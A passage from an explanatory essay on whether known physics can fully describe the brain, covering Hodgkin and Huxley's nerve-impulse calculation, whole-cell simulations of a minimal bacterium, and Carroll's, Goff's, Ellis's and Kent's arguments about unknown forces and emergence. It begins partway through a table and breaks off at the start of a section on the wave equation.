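| Leak | 0.3 | −50 + 54.4 = 4.4 | 1.32 (outward) |

The total is 10.16 outward, so the voltage falls at 10.16 millivolts per millisecond. After a hundredth of a millisecond it is −50.10 millivolts. Meanwhile the sodium gates begin to open. At −50 millivolts their α is 0.582 and their β is 1.738, so m grows at 0.582 × 0.947 − 1.738 × 0.0529 = 0.459 per millisecond and reaches 0.0575 by the end of the step. The equation cubes m, so this small change raises the sodium conductance by 28 per cent.

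The next step starts from the new values. After roughly 0.2 milliseconds, the inward sodium current exceeds the other two, and the voltage starts to rise. The rising voltage opens more sodium gates, which makes it rise faster. Then the plugs close, the potassium gates open, and the voltage falls back.

Huxley did the arithmetic on a hand-cranked calculator because Cambridge's electronic computer was out of service for six months. According to Brown, calculating an impulse that happened everywhere along the fibre at once took perhaps eight hours, and calculating one that travelled took three weeks.

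The equation for a travelling impulse has an extra term for the current that flows along the fibre, and this term contains the unknown speed. Huxley had to guess a speed and run the calculation. With a wrong guess, the computed voltage went towards plus or minus infinity; only the correct speed brought it back to rest. The calculation gave a constant K of 10,470 per second, which depends only on the membrane. The speed is then √(Ka/2RC), where a is the fibre's radius (0.0238 centimetres), R is the electrical resistivity of its contents (35.4 ohm-centimetres) and C is the membrane's capacitance (one millionth of a farad per square centimetre). This gives 18.8 metres per second, 11 per cent below the 21.2 that Hodgkin and Huxley measured in the same fibre.

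The equations also gave roughly the right threshold for firing and the right delay before a fibre can fire again. They even reproduced the odd way a fibre can fire when someone switches off a current that has been holding it below its resting voltage.

The calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, mainly because potassium started to flow too soon in the equations. A fifth or sixth power of n might have fitted the delay in potassium flow better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement justified the extra complication. The calculated exchange of potassium across the membrane was also too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for that.

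Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the more than twenty experimental numbers in their equations to measurements on clamped membranes, in which no impulse can travel, and did not adjust them before calculating the impulse. It is easy to fit a curve with so many numbers, but they pointed out that adjusting the equations to fit the impulse would have been extremely difficult, because it was usually impossible to foresee how changing one equation would affect the final result.

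### What moves the gates

This success is weaker evidence against an unknown force in nerves than it may seem. If a vital force helped open the sodium gates, it would have done so in the clamp experiments too. The fitted values of α and β would have included its effect, and the calculated impulse would still have matched the real one. The calculation shows that the gates can account for the impulse if they behave the same way during it as in the clamp experiments, but it doesn't show what moves them.

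Hodgkin and Huxley saw "little hope" of calculating the conductances from first principles. They called their equations an empirical description and warned that the equations' success was not evidence for the mechanism they had imagined. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never mention ion channels, the proteins that ions pass through.

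Hodgkin and Huxley did learn something about the gates from general physics. If a particle with one unit of charge can sit on either side of a membrane, the odds of finding it on one side rather than the other change by a factor of 2.7 for every 25-millivolt change in the voltage across the membrane. A particle with six units needs only about 4 millivolts for the same change. Hodgkin and Huxley found that 4 millivolts was enough to change the sodium conductance by that factor, so they inferred that about six units of charge, on one particle or several, must move when the gates open. In 1973, Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla detected the tiny current that the moving charges produce.

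Other experiments tested whether a nerve needs anything besides ions and a membrane to conduct impulses. In 1961, Hodgkin and two colleagues squeezed the contents out of squid nerve fibres and refilled them with salt solution. The fibres still conducted impulses, so whatever drives the impulse must be in the membrane or the salts.

Simulations of single channels come closer to fundamental physics. In 2012, a team at D. E. Shaw Research in New York simulated a potassium channel atom by atom. When the voltage changed, charged parts of the protein shifted, which opened or closed the pore. Researchers take the forces for such simulations from quantum calculations and from measurements on small molecules, so the simulation could not have included a force that acts only in living nerves. This makes it better evidence that ordinary forces are enough to move the gates than the 1952 calculation was.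 The evidence is still limited, because the team studied one channel and applied much stronger voltages than a nerve produces.

### A cell with 493 genes

A nerve impulse is only one of a living cell's activities. To study a cell that does as little as possible, biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States removed the genes that *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, could manage without in a laboratory. Their first minimal cell kept 473 of 901 genes. A sturdier version, JCVI-syn3A, has 493 genes, of which 452 code for proteins. It is a sphere less than half a thousandth of a millimetre across and takes about 105 minutes to double.

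A group led by the chemist Zaida Luthey-Schulten at the University of Illinois has built computer models of this cell. *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with more than 7,000 reactions. It used rate equations like the ones for nerve gates to calculate the cell's chemistry, such as the breakdown of sugar. Reactions that involve genes depend on very few molecules, so chance matters, and the program used random numbers to decide when each one happened. For example, a cell starts to copy its DNA when enough molecules of the protein DnaA have lined up near the starting point. In the simulated cells, this happened anywhere from 3 to 36 minutes into the cycle.

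The 2022 model came in two versions. One treated the cell as a well-stirred fluid and took about four hours to compute up to two hours of the cell's life. The other tracked the positions of the large molecules, including 503 ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) placed according to electron microscope images. This version took eight to ten hours on a graphics processor to compute the first 20 minutes of the cell's life, so the group ran it for only eight cells and stopped at 20 minutes.

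Several results agreed with experiments. In the well-stirred version, the cell's surface doubled in 97 minutes on average, compared with a measured doubling time of 105 minutes. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the average excludes simulated cells that stalled, while a real culture may contain sick cells. In the spatial version, half of the RNA copies of a gene broke down within 1.97 minutes on average, close to the 2 minutes measured in a related bacterium. The well-stirred version gave 3.4 minutes.

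The model did not match how real cells copy their DNA. In real growing cells, Thornburg and colleagues found more than three copies of the place where copying starts for every copy of the place where it ends, so many cells must begin a second round before they finish the first. The model did not allow that, so its ratio could never exceed two. The model's amounts of some small molecules also varied more from cell to cell than seemed plausible, perhaps because it left out some of the proteins that regulate them.

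About 16 per cent of the simulated cells stalled, though nobody had programmed them to. The cell uses one molecule of PEP to bring in each sugar molecule, and makes two molecules of PEP from that sugar. If other reactions take more than half of the PEP, the cell brings in less and less sugar until it cannot make any more PEP. The stalled cells recovered when the group gave the model back a gene that engineers had removed from the real cell. Biologists could test this by putting the gene back into living cells.

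Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the whole cycle in space and time, including division into two daughter cells. Unlike the earlier version, this one reproduced the ratio of starting points to end points. It also matched the measured doubling time, RNA lifetimes, protein distributions and ribosome counts. According to *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, in the newsletter Plenty of Room, they simulated 50 cells.

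The group used Delta, a supercomputer described in the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). According to Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium's Full Life Cycle*, simulating one cell cycle took six days, about 80 times as long as a real cell takes, and the average timing of division was within about two minutes of the real cells'.

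Only some of this agreement is independent evidence. The group used microscope images to constrain how the simulated cell grew, so its growth was partly an input. The University of Illinois also says the researchers repeatedly refined the simulations after comparing them with experiments. A match after such refinement is weaker evidence than Hodgkin and Huxley's match for the speed of the nerve impulse, which they calculated without adjusting anything.

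The list of parts also has gaps. The 2022 paper lists the function of 87 of the 452 protein-coding genes, about a fifth, as unclear. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* identifies 30 genes of unclear function that the cell cannot live without. Some reactions in the 2022 model have no known gene, and the group assumed that uncharacterised proteins carry them out.

*Challenges in observing transcription–translation for bottom-up synthetic biology* takes the 79 unassigned genes in the earlier, 473-gene cell as a sign that a living system is more than the sum of its parts. But not knowing what a gene does is no reason to think that the cell has powers beyond those of its parts. The unassigned genes do mean that nobody can yet check the whole cell against physics, because a model cannot properly include a protein whose function is unknown.

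### Where the numbers came from

The models of the nerve and the cell both combine general physics with numbers from experiments:

| Origin | Nerve impulse | Minimal cell, 2022 model |
|---|---|---|
| General physics and chemistry | Electric charge balances | Atoms balance in each reaction |
| Measured on the same organism | Membrane capacity, conductances | Genome, most protein counts, ribosome positions |
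| Measured elsewhere | None of importance | Most reaction rates |
| Fitted or adjusted | α and β curves, powers of m and n | Counts of several enzymes |
| Calculated | Shape, threshold and speed of the impulse | Doubling time, RNA lifetimes, energy use |

The minimal cell model has an advantage in the third row because most of its reaction rates came from studies of related organisms, many of them done on purified enzymes in test tubes. If a special law changed how enzymes work inside a living cell, a model that used test-tube rates should have made badly wrong predictions. The model got the doubling time roughly right, which is some evidence against such a law. The nerve calculation could not provide this kind of evidence.

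The fourth row weakens this evidence. Experimenters had counted 227 copies of a sugar-splitting enzyme, a low number compared with other bacteria. Thornburg and colleagues raised it to 775, based on the enzyme's concentration in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, so that the reaction would better fit its known chemistry. They also raised the counts of two enzymes that make the membrane, partly because the counting method tends to miss such proteins. These corrections are sensible, but corrections this large could hide a real departure from known physics.

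Starting from atoms would avoid most of these fitted numbers, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. A sphere of water the size of a small JCVI-syn3A cell contains about three billion atoms. Simulations of atoms usually advance in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating 100 minutes would take three billion billion steps. A machine that did a million steps a second would need about 95,000 years, and an exact quantum simulation would take far more computation.

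Researchers have started by treating small groups of atoms as single beads. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes such a model of JCVI-syn3A at half its usual diameter, with 7,193 proteins. The model provides a starting arrangement for the molecules but is still far from a simulation of the cell's life.

### What Anderson, Laughlin and Pines, and Cartwright infer

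The physicist Philip Anderson argued in "More Is Different" (1972) that scientists should expect to get stuck like this. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that this lets anyone work out the rest of science from them.

One of his examples was ammonia, the molecule whose structure Broad's archangel could work out. Its nitrogen atom sits on one side of three hydrogen atoms, but it passes through to the other side and back about thirty billion times a second. On average it spends equal time on each side, as the symmetry of the laws would suggest. A sugar molecule from a plant is much larger and comes in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and in practice it never flips. The laws are just as symmetrical for sugar, but chemists had to study real sugars to find out which form plants make.

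Anderson concluded that each level of size and complexity needs its own concepts and laws. "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry," he wrote. The nerve gates fit his description well, since Hodgkin and Huxley had to discover them by experimenting on nerves. But his view is compatible with step 2, because the new laws he had in mind are weakly emergent.

Robert Laughlin and David Pines were more sceptical in "The Theory of Everything" (2000). They agreed that the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei is correct for everyday matter, but said that no computer will ever solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. In their view, the approximations used for larger systems work only because experiments have guided them. They also argued that some behaviour of large systems follows from principles of organisation and does not depend on the underlying details.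 For instance, the magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in units of the same size, to very high precision, whatever the ring's metal or impurities.

Their argument counts against deriving a brain from the laws of physics but favors simulating one, because a programmer can leave out the details if they do not matter. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the nerve impulse almost correctly without knowing that channels were proteins. But nerves are much more sensitive to small changes than superconductors are. Changing a single amino acid in a sodium channel can cause epilepsy, so a programmer would have to find out which details matter.

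Unlike the three physicists, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright does not accept that the laws of physics hold everywhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown by the wind across a square in Vienna. Physicists can calculate how a dropped coin falls, but they have no model that gives the wind's whole effect on the note as a force. Without such a model, Cartwright sees no reason to believe that Newton's law must determine the note's path. She thinks that laws hold in well-shielded arrangements, such as the solar system or a good laboratory experiment, and that the rest of the world may be a patchwork with different laws, or none, in different places.

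If she is right, step 2 is doubtful, because a brain is more like the windy square than like the solar system. The fitted numbers are also consistent with her view, since in a patchwork world scientists would have to measure each new system afresh.

The two calculations partly answer Cartwright. Hodgkin and Huxley found their rules in a clamped membrane, which is clearly a shielded arrangement, but the rules also predicted the impulse in an unclamped one. Likewise, rates measured in test tubes worked reasonably well in a model of a crowded cell. In a patchwork world there would be no particular reason to expect either result. Cartwright could reply that a squid fibre in a dish is still a laboratory arrangement, and Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that its resting voltage was different in the living animal. That is a fair point about the squid, but her view would be more convincing if someone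 had found parts of a cell that stopped following the laws they follow elsewhere.

Failing to derive something from the laws of physics doesn't show that it breaks them, and the same was true of Wilczek's cell cycle. Nobody has worked out from the rules of chess whether White can always win, yet every legal game follows the rules. Anderson, Laughlin and Pines likewise describe a limit on what people can calculate.

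The same point also limits what a defender of step 2 can claim. Without a calculation to compare with measurements, a small breach of the laws could go unnoticed. Even with a calculation, one could go unnoticed in the nerve impulse. K would have to be 27 per cent larger to raise the calculated speed of 18.8 metres per second to the measured 21.2. Nobody took that gap as a sign of new physics, since nerve fibres vary and the equations were known to be approximate. A weak unknown force on the ions would not have shown up, so ruling one out takes far more sensitive experiments.

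## Whether unknown particles or forces could act in the brain

A force too weak to show up in a calorimeter or in the speed of a nerve impulse could still nudge a few ions in a brain. The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that no such force exists. His evidence comes from particle colliders and laboratory tests of gravity, and none of it from brains. The argument runs as follows:

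- Whatever laws govern everyday life, they take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
- The Core Theory has this form and agrees with every experiment under everyday conditions.
- Anyone who wanted to change it could only alter how the known fields behave or add new fields.
- Altering the known fields enough to matter would break the rules of effective field theory, and experiments leave little room for it.
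- Any new field must have particles that are too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to matter.
- So physicists have good reason to think that they know the laws behind everyday life completely.

"Everyday life" includes all of biology, chemistry and technology. It leaves out black holes, the early universe and dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. Carroll expects physicists to keep finding new particles and forces in those areas.

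### Energy and the cutoff

In quantum field theory, each kind of particle is a vibration of a field that fills space. An electron, for example, is one unit of vibration in the electron field. Vibrations with shorter wavelengths have more energy, and nobody knows how fields behave at the shortest wavelengths. An effective field theory therefore has a cutoff, an energy above which physicists do not use it.

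In the early 1970s, the physicist Kenneth Wilson explained why this works. Whatever happens above the cutoff can affect lower energies in only two ways. It can change quantities such as the electron's mass and charge, which experimenters measure anyway, and it can add extra terms to the equations. Carroll illustrates the extra terms with the potential energy V of a single field φ:

V = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

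Here m is the mass of the field's particle, Λ is the cutoff, and the c's are dimensionless numbers that physicists expect to be roughly 1. In a process with energy E, the φ⁶ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (E/Λ)², so it hardly matters when E is far below the cutoff.

Physicists measure these energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.

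| Process | Electronvolts per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Upper limit for chemistry in living things | 10² |
| Fusing two heavy hydrogen nuclei | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Limit of thorough collider tests | 10¹¹ |

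Protons in the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva collide at 10¹³ electronvolts, but the smaller particles inside them share that energy, so Carroll sets the cutoff, Λ, at 10¹¹ electronvolts. *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, a companion paper by Carroll, gives the energy for living things, E, as 10² electronvolts. Unknown physics above the cutoff would then alter brain chemistry by about (E/Λ)², which is 10⁻¹⁸, or one part in a billion billion.

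This estimate assumes that the c's are roughly 1, which physicists expect but no law requires. Similar reasoning has failed badly for the energy of empty space, predicting far more than astronomers observe. In that case a term turned out much smaller than expected, but to matter in a neuron, a suppressed term would have to be enormously larger than expected. Such a term would also have dominated high-energy collisions, where the suppression is weak, and experimenters would have noticed it.

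### A particle nobody has seen

A new field might instead produce particles that pass through the brain undetected. Philip Pullman's novel *The Amber Spyglass*, which Carroll cites, imagines particles that are attracted to conscious creatures. To affect a neuron, such a particle would have to push on the neuron's electrons or nuclei by exchanging some other particle with them.

In quantum field theory, the formula for an X bouncing off an electron also gives the chance that an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, will destroy each other and produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists call this crossing symmetry. It means that a collider can make any particle capable of disturbing the electrons in a brain.

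An X would leave no track in a detector, but physicists can look for it indirectly. The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran near Geneva from 1989 to 2000, made millions of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once. The more ways a Z can decay, the shorter its life and the wider the spread in its measured energy. Some of the decays produce neutrinos, which also escape unseen, so physicists give the result as a number of neutrino species. The Core Theory has three, and the measured number was 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

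If the Z produced an unknown particle as often as each type of neutrino, the count would have been about four. A particle produced a tenth as often would have added 0.1, which is twelve times the measurement's uncertainty. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass, or about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts, interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do.

Neutrinos almost never interact with the body. About ten trillion pass through each square centimetre of it every second, yet roughly one hits an atom in the body over a lifetime. An unknown particle would need to interact far more strongly than neutrinos do to matter to a brain.

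Physicists have since corrected the count. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) showed that the LEP teams had overlooked how the crowded beams disturbed each other. It also updated the theory, which changes the count to 2.9846 before the beam correction. *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP* (2019) gives that correction as 0.0072, and adding it brings the count to about 2.992, closer to three than before.

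The neutrino count directly limits only particles that the Z can decay into. An X that interacted through a new force, but not through the weak nuclear force, might barely change the count. Other searches cover some of these cases. LEP physicists also looked for collisions in which they detected only a flash of light, because an escaping pair of X particles could look like that.

An unknown particle heavier than about 10¹¹ electronvolts might be too heavy for colliders to produce, but it would have to be rare, or astronomers would have detected its gravity. At that mass, the solar system could contain at most about three per litre, which is about four in a human brain at any moment.

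The known particles cannot have an undiscovered mental property, at least not one that varies. Carroll points out that if every electron could be either happy or sad, electrons would scatter off one another at different rates from the ones physicists measure. The periodic table would change too. The innermost shell of an atom holds two electrons because an electron's spin has two possible states. If each electron could also be happy or sad, there would be four possible states and the shell would hold four electrons. Beryllium, which has four electrons, would then be an inert gas like helium.

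### A fifth force

Some fields, such as gravity, interact so weakly that nobody could detect their particles one at a time, but together the particles can produce a force. A new force of this kind, a "fifth force", might in principle link neurons or even whole brains.

Physicists usually search for one by looking for errors in Newton's law of gravity. *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation* (2024) gives the standard formula for the energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

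V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r)(1 + αe^(−r/λ))

G is Newton's constant, α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity, and λ is its range. Beyond that range the force quickly fades. Relying on a 2009 review, Carroll gives these limits:

| Range of the force | Greatest strength that experiments allow |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | A thousandth of gravity |
| 100 micrometres | About the same as gravity |
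| 1 micrometre | A billion times gravity |

Limits on new forces have since improved at the scale of most human cells, which are between 10 and 100 micrometres across. *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law* (Lee and Adelberger, 2020) describes a detector that hangs beside a rotating plate, both with patterns of holes. As the plate turns, its gravity twists the detector back and forth, and an extra force would change the twist. Newton's law fitted the results down to a gap of 52 micrometres, and any new force as strong as gravity must have a range below 38.6 micrometres.

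At shorter distances the tests are much weaker. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (2026) still calls their precision poor. They leave room for a force a billion times stronger than gravity between neighbouring parts of a neuron, but gravity between such small things is almost nothing. Two adjacent cubes of brain tissue, each one micrometre wide and weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, attract each other gravitationally with a force of about 7 × 10⁻²⁹ newtons. A force a billion times stronger, acting over a whole micrometre, would supply 7 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. The random jostling of a single molecule at body temperature involves about 60,000 times as much energy.

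Carroll makes the same point by comparing a possible fifth force with electricity. At one micrometre, the strongest fifth force that experiments still allow is 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as the electric force between two protons. Positive and negative charges in a cell mostly cancel, but the remaining electric force would still be far stronger than the fifth force.

### Newton's law and Hempel's dilemma

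Carroll argues that an effective field theory has a stated limit, an energy called the cutoff, while Newton's law of gravity had none. Astronomers had excellent reasons to trust Newton's law before Mercury's orbit showed that it was slightly wrong, but they could not tell from the law where it would fail. It fails where gravity is strong, but for all anyone knew it might have failed where gravity was very weak, or for fast objects, or for antimatter. If the general principles behind an effective field theory are right, it should hold for everything below the cutoff, including arrangements of matter that nobody has tested. For a brain to fall outside the limit, physicists would have to be wrong about the cutoff by a factor of a billion.

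Naming one theory also helps with Hempel's dilemma, the philosopher Carl Hempel's puzzle about what "physical" means. The claim that everything in the brain is physical is probably false if "physical" means "described by today's physics", which is incomplete. If it means "described by the final physics of the future", the claim is almost empty, because nobody knows what that theory will contain. It might even include minds among its basic ingredients.

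Carroll avoids the first problem by limiting his claim to everyday conditions. Dark matter shows that the Core Theory is incomplete, but not that it is wrong about neurons. He avoids the second problem by stating exactly which theory he means. If a calcium ion in a neuron moved in a way the Core Theory rules out, his claim would be false, even if physicists later counted the new law as physics. This answer works for step 2, which is about how matter in the brain behaves, but not for the broader claim that everything is physical.

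### What the argument takes for granted

Carroll explicitly assumes that the world is entirely physical and that effective field theory is the right framework for everyday energies. The first assumption rules out souls from the start, so the argument can't refute anyone who believes that souls move atoms. Pitts found the same fault in the argument from energy conservation.

The second is better supported. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any theory that obeys quantum mechanics and relativity will look like a quantum field theory at low energies, as long as distant experiments do not affect each other and the theory has particles. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Experimenters have tested its assumptions very accurately, but mostly with small numbers of particles or with simple materials.

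Of the Core Theory's ingredients, locality matters most for brains. It means that a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point. An electron cannot respond directly to the shape of the object it is in, so it behaves the same way in a rock as in a brain. Carroll admits that a nonlocal force might depend on how particles are arranged, so the same particles might produce it in a human brain but not in a cantaloupe. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to.

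Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, write out a law under which electrons would behave differently in brains. An electron's next state would be the sum of three terms. The first describes what the electron does on its own, and the second describes how nearby particles affect it. The third is new and is multiplied by a "filter" that is zero when a few particles collide in an accelerator and nonzero when atoms are arranged as they are in a brain. Every collider experiment would then agree with the Core Theory, even though electrons in brains violated it. They call this logically possible but say that nothing in physics gives reason to expect it.

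They distinguish two versions, which would have different consequences for a simulation. In one, the third term depends only on the particles, so a programmer could add it to the equations. In the other, it also depends on new quantities that the particles do not determine, so the programmer would also have to measure those quantities in the brain and learn the laws they follow.

The physicist Don Page (2020) objects in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that very few experiments in fundamental physics take place inside conscious beings, because inanimate matter is much easier to work with. He writes that reading Carroll's book *The Big Picture* critically helped him see how little direct evidence there is that the Core Theory describes conscious beings.

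Carroll argues that particles in the brain are so thinly spread that physicists have no reason to expect known physics to fail there. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles. An electron's natural size in particle physics is its Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, and if the brain were divided into cubes of that width, fewer than one in 100,000 would contain a particle. This is a good answer to someone who thinks brains are too crowded for known physics to hold. But it measures only how closely packed the particles are, and people who believe the brain has special laws think the particles' organisation matters.

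Carroll's case is close to decisive if effective field theory holds in brains, because the gaps in the collider and gravity tests are far too small to matter to a neuron. But if the theory might not hold there, those tests are weak evidence against a law that operates only in brains, for the same reason that the measurements on yeast were. Nobody has found a comparable law in crystals, enzymes or nerve fibres, all of which are highly organised. That is a reason to doubt that brains have one, but a much weaker reason than the collider results suggest.

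### Goff and Carroll on strong emergence

The philosopher Philip Goff is a panpsychist, which means he thinks consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. On one version of his view, properties such as electric charge are themselves simple forms of consciousness. Particles then move as physicists say they do, so this version does not conflict with step 2. On another version, conscious brains also have strongly emergent powers.

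In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, a response to Goff's book *Galileo's Error*, Carroll argues that strong emergence is incompatible with effective field theory. Anyone who proposes new mental powers must say how they change the equations. For example, an electron's charge and mass might depend on whether it is in a conscious brain, or the mind might alter the odds of quantum events. The first change would seem to violate conservation of energy, unless matter could exchange energy with something mental. The second would alter a basic rule of quantum mechanics.

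In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff replies by imagining a being that knows every particle and field in his brain and uses the Core Theory to predict what they will do next. He says that if strong emergence is real, some of these predictions will be wrong. But he denies that this changes the Core Theory, which he takes to describe only the powers that particles have by themselves. In his view, the brain as a whole adds further powers, and both sets of powers together determine what happens.

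In a later blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll rejects this way out. A theory of consciousness either leaves the behaviour described by the Core Theory intact or changes it. He is willing to consider a theory that changes it, but he wants its author to write it down: "Show me the equations".

Suppose the Core Theory gives a certain ion a 50 per cent chance of passing through a channel in the next millisecond, but in a conscious brain the chance is really 60 per cent. Carroll is right that this would contradict the theory, because the calculation already included every particle and field in the brain. Goff would say that the theory was right about the ion and that the brain added the other ten percentage points. Either way, a simulation that left out those ten points would go wrong, so this disagreement doesn't affect step 2.

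Goff is more convincing when he says that experiments must decide. An ordinary experiment could test a theory that predicts a 60 per cent chance of an outcome where the standard theory predicts 50, although *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) places strong emergence of consciousness outside the scope of scientific method.

Goff also thinks that neuroscientists know too little to say what such a test would find. He once accepted Papineau's argument that they would have found special forces by now, but changed his mind after talking to neuroscientists. He notes that one pixel of a functional brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. That is a fair reason to doubt that anyone knows how brains produce thoughts, but a weaker reason to expect a new force, because a force would act on ions and molecules, which physiologists can study one channel at a time.

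### Ellis and Rovelli on downward causation

The cosmologist George Ellis argues in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) that high-level things such as thoughts and social rules have real effects on the particles below them. He calls this downward causation. His paper includes an exchange with the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who thinks the particles and their laws are enough to explain what happens.

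Rovelli accepts that smoking causes cancer and that excitement moves electrons around in his body, but he says that smoking and excitement are themselves arrangements of particles. He imagines two planets where people play chess by slightly different rules. The rules affect how the players move their hands, but only because the players remember different rules, and different memories require different connections in their brains. So the rules cannot differ unless the particles do.

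Ellis accepts this for very short times, when the brain's structure stays fixed. Over longer times, he argues, a brain's starting state cannot determine what it will do, because new information keeps arriving and learning changes the connections. For example, a person who hears about a pandemic behaves differently afterwards, and the news was not in their brain the day before. Rovelli replies that the physical description must then include the surroundings. Ellis answers that even a description of the whole universe would not be enough, because quantum events are random and tiny differences in the weather can grow until they change what people do.

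These points are true, but they do not count against known physics. Rovelli claims only that the particles determine the probabilities of what happens next, which allows for chance. A brain that learns also obeys the laws of physics. Ellis's example is the opening and closing of ion channels, which changes where ions can flow. A channel is made of atoms, so a description that includes those atoms includes the change.

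Ellis says that "microphysics certainly is not wrong" and that context does not alter its laws, so he disagrees with Carroll much less than Goff does. In *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020), he accepts Chalmers's definition of strong emergence and argues that biology contains examples, but that definition does not require atoms in a brain to move in ways that physics forbids. His argument is useful to anyone building a simulation because it implies that the program needs a stream of realistic input as well as a brain.

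### William James's argument

In "Are We Automata?" (1879), the psychologist William James argued that consciousness affects behaviour, against the view that feelings are a by-product with no effects. Burns hurt and food tastes good to a hungry person, as one would expect if pain and pleasure steered behaviour. If feelings had no effects, a burn could feel pleasant and the nerves would still pull the hand away, so natural selection could not have favoured creatures whose feelings matched what helped or harmed them.

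The physicist Adrian Kent (2026) argues in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that if consciousness is something beyond the known laws and affects behaviour, then those laws cannot fully describe how matter moves in brains. He uses this argument to support a search for new physics. He puts the probability of new laws connected with consciousness at 0.2, and the probability that they would allow an effective consciousness meter at 0.15.

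Kent grants that current physics describes living creatures very well and that nobody has seen any dramatic anomaly, so the new effects would have to be very subtle. He says he is still struggling to sketch a model in which an active consciousness would explain why feelings fit behaviour so well. His figure of 0.2 is a compromise between arguments he thinks point in opposite directions. He adds that thoughtful people disagree radically about consciousness and that scientists have tended to be overconfident in their current theories.

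James's argument works only for someone who already thinks that feelings are separate from brain processes. If the pain of a burn is the process that pulls the hand away, selection could shape the pain by shaping the process, without a new law. Kent rejects that view because he can consistently imagine the same physical world without experience in it. Readers who do not share that intuition have little reason to assign a probability as high as 0.2. For readers who share it, the argument is a real difficulty for a position like Chalmers's, on which experience may have no physical effects.

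### How to look for a law of this kind

Hospital MRI scans already provide one kind of test. In a magnetic field, the nucleus of a hydrogen atom wobbles at a rate that depends on its charge and mass, and the scanner picks up the resulting radio signal. If charges or masses changed inside conscious brains, the signal from an awake person's head would be at the wrong frequency. The measured frequency is within a few millionths of that from a jar of water, and ordinary magnetic effects of tissue account for the difference. This rules out the simplest version of the changes that Carroll described, at least for hydrogen nuclei, but it does not test whether something occasionally pushes ions.

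Page proposes looking for signals that cross part of the brain faster than light. He reasons that a conscious perception contains too much information to depend on the fields at a single point, so any law linking perceptions to fields must involve many places at once. If perceptions also affected matter under that law, a signal could cross the region instantly. Experimenters might send X-rays into one side and check whether any came out the other side sooner than light could have crossed.

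The head start would be tiny. Page guesses the region could be from 3 nanometres to 10 centimetres wide, which light crosses in between 10 billionths of a billionth of a second and 0.3 billionths of a second. The X-rays would have to be weak enough to be safe, and the effect might be too faint to stand out from quantum noise. Page thinks the effect probably does not exist, but that the idea deserves attention because finding it would be so astonishing.

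Kent lists other possibilities, including searches for odd results from quantum computers and experiments on entangled particles in which people far apart observe the outcomes directly.

A more direct experiment would compare the same ion channels in an animal's brain while the animal is awake and during dreamless sleep. According to known physics, a channel is equally likely to open in both states if the temperature, voltage and chemistry are the same. The experiment could test this even though nobody can calculate from the Core Theory exactly how often a channel should open.

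Suppose a new force changed the odds of a channel opening by 1 per cent. A channel that is normally open half the time would then be open 50.25 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need about two million independent observations in each state to be confident that the difference was not due to chance.

Keeping everything else equal would be harder than collecting the data. For a channel as sensitive to voltage as the sodium channels in the squid's nerve, a change of 0.04 millivolts would have the same effect as the new force. Sleep also changes the chemicals around neurons. Experimenters would therefore have to show that any difference between waking and sleep remained after they had matched the voltage, temperature and chemistry. If they found no difference, they could rule out an effect of about 1 per cent on that channel, but looking for one ten times smaller would take a hundred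 times as many observations.

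## Whether the laws of physics can be computed

Even if no unknown force acts in neurons, a computer can reproduce a brain only if it can calculate what the known laws imply. A law can determine what will happen without giving anyone a way to calculate it. Suppose somebody numbers all possible computer programs, and a lamp obeys one rule: n seconds after midnight, it flashes if program n would eventually stop, and stays dark if program n would run for ever. The lamp's behaviour isn't random, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will stop, so no computer could predict everything the lamp will do.

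Nobody has found a lamp like that. But in 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an uncomputable result in the equation for sound waves, one of the most familiar in physics.

### The wave equation

In three dimensions the equation is

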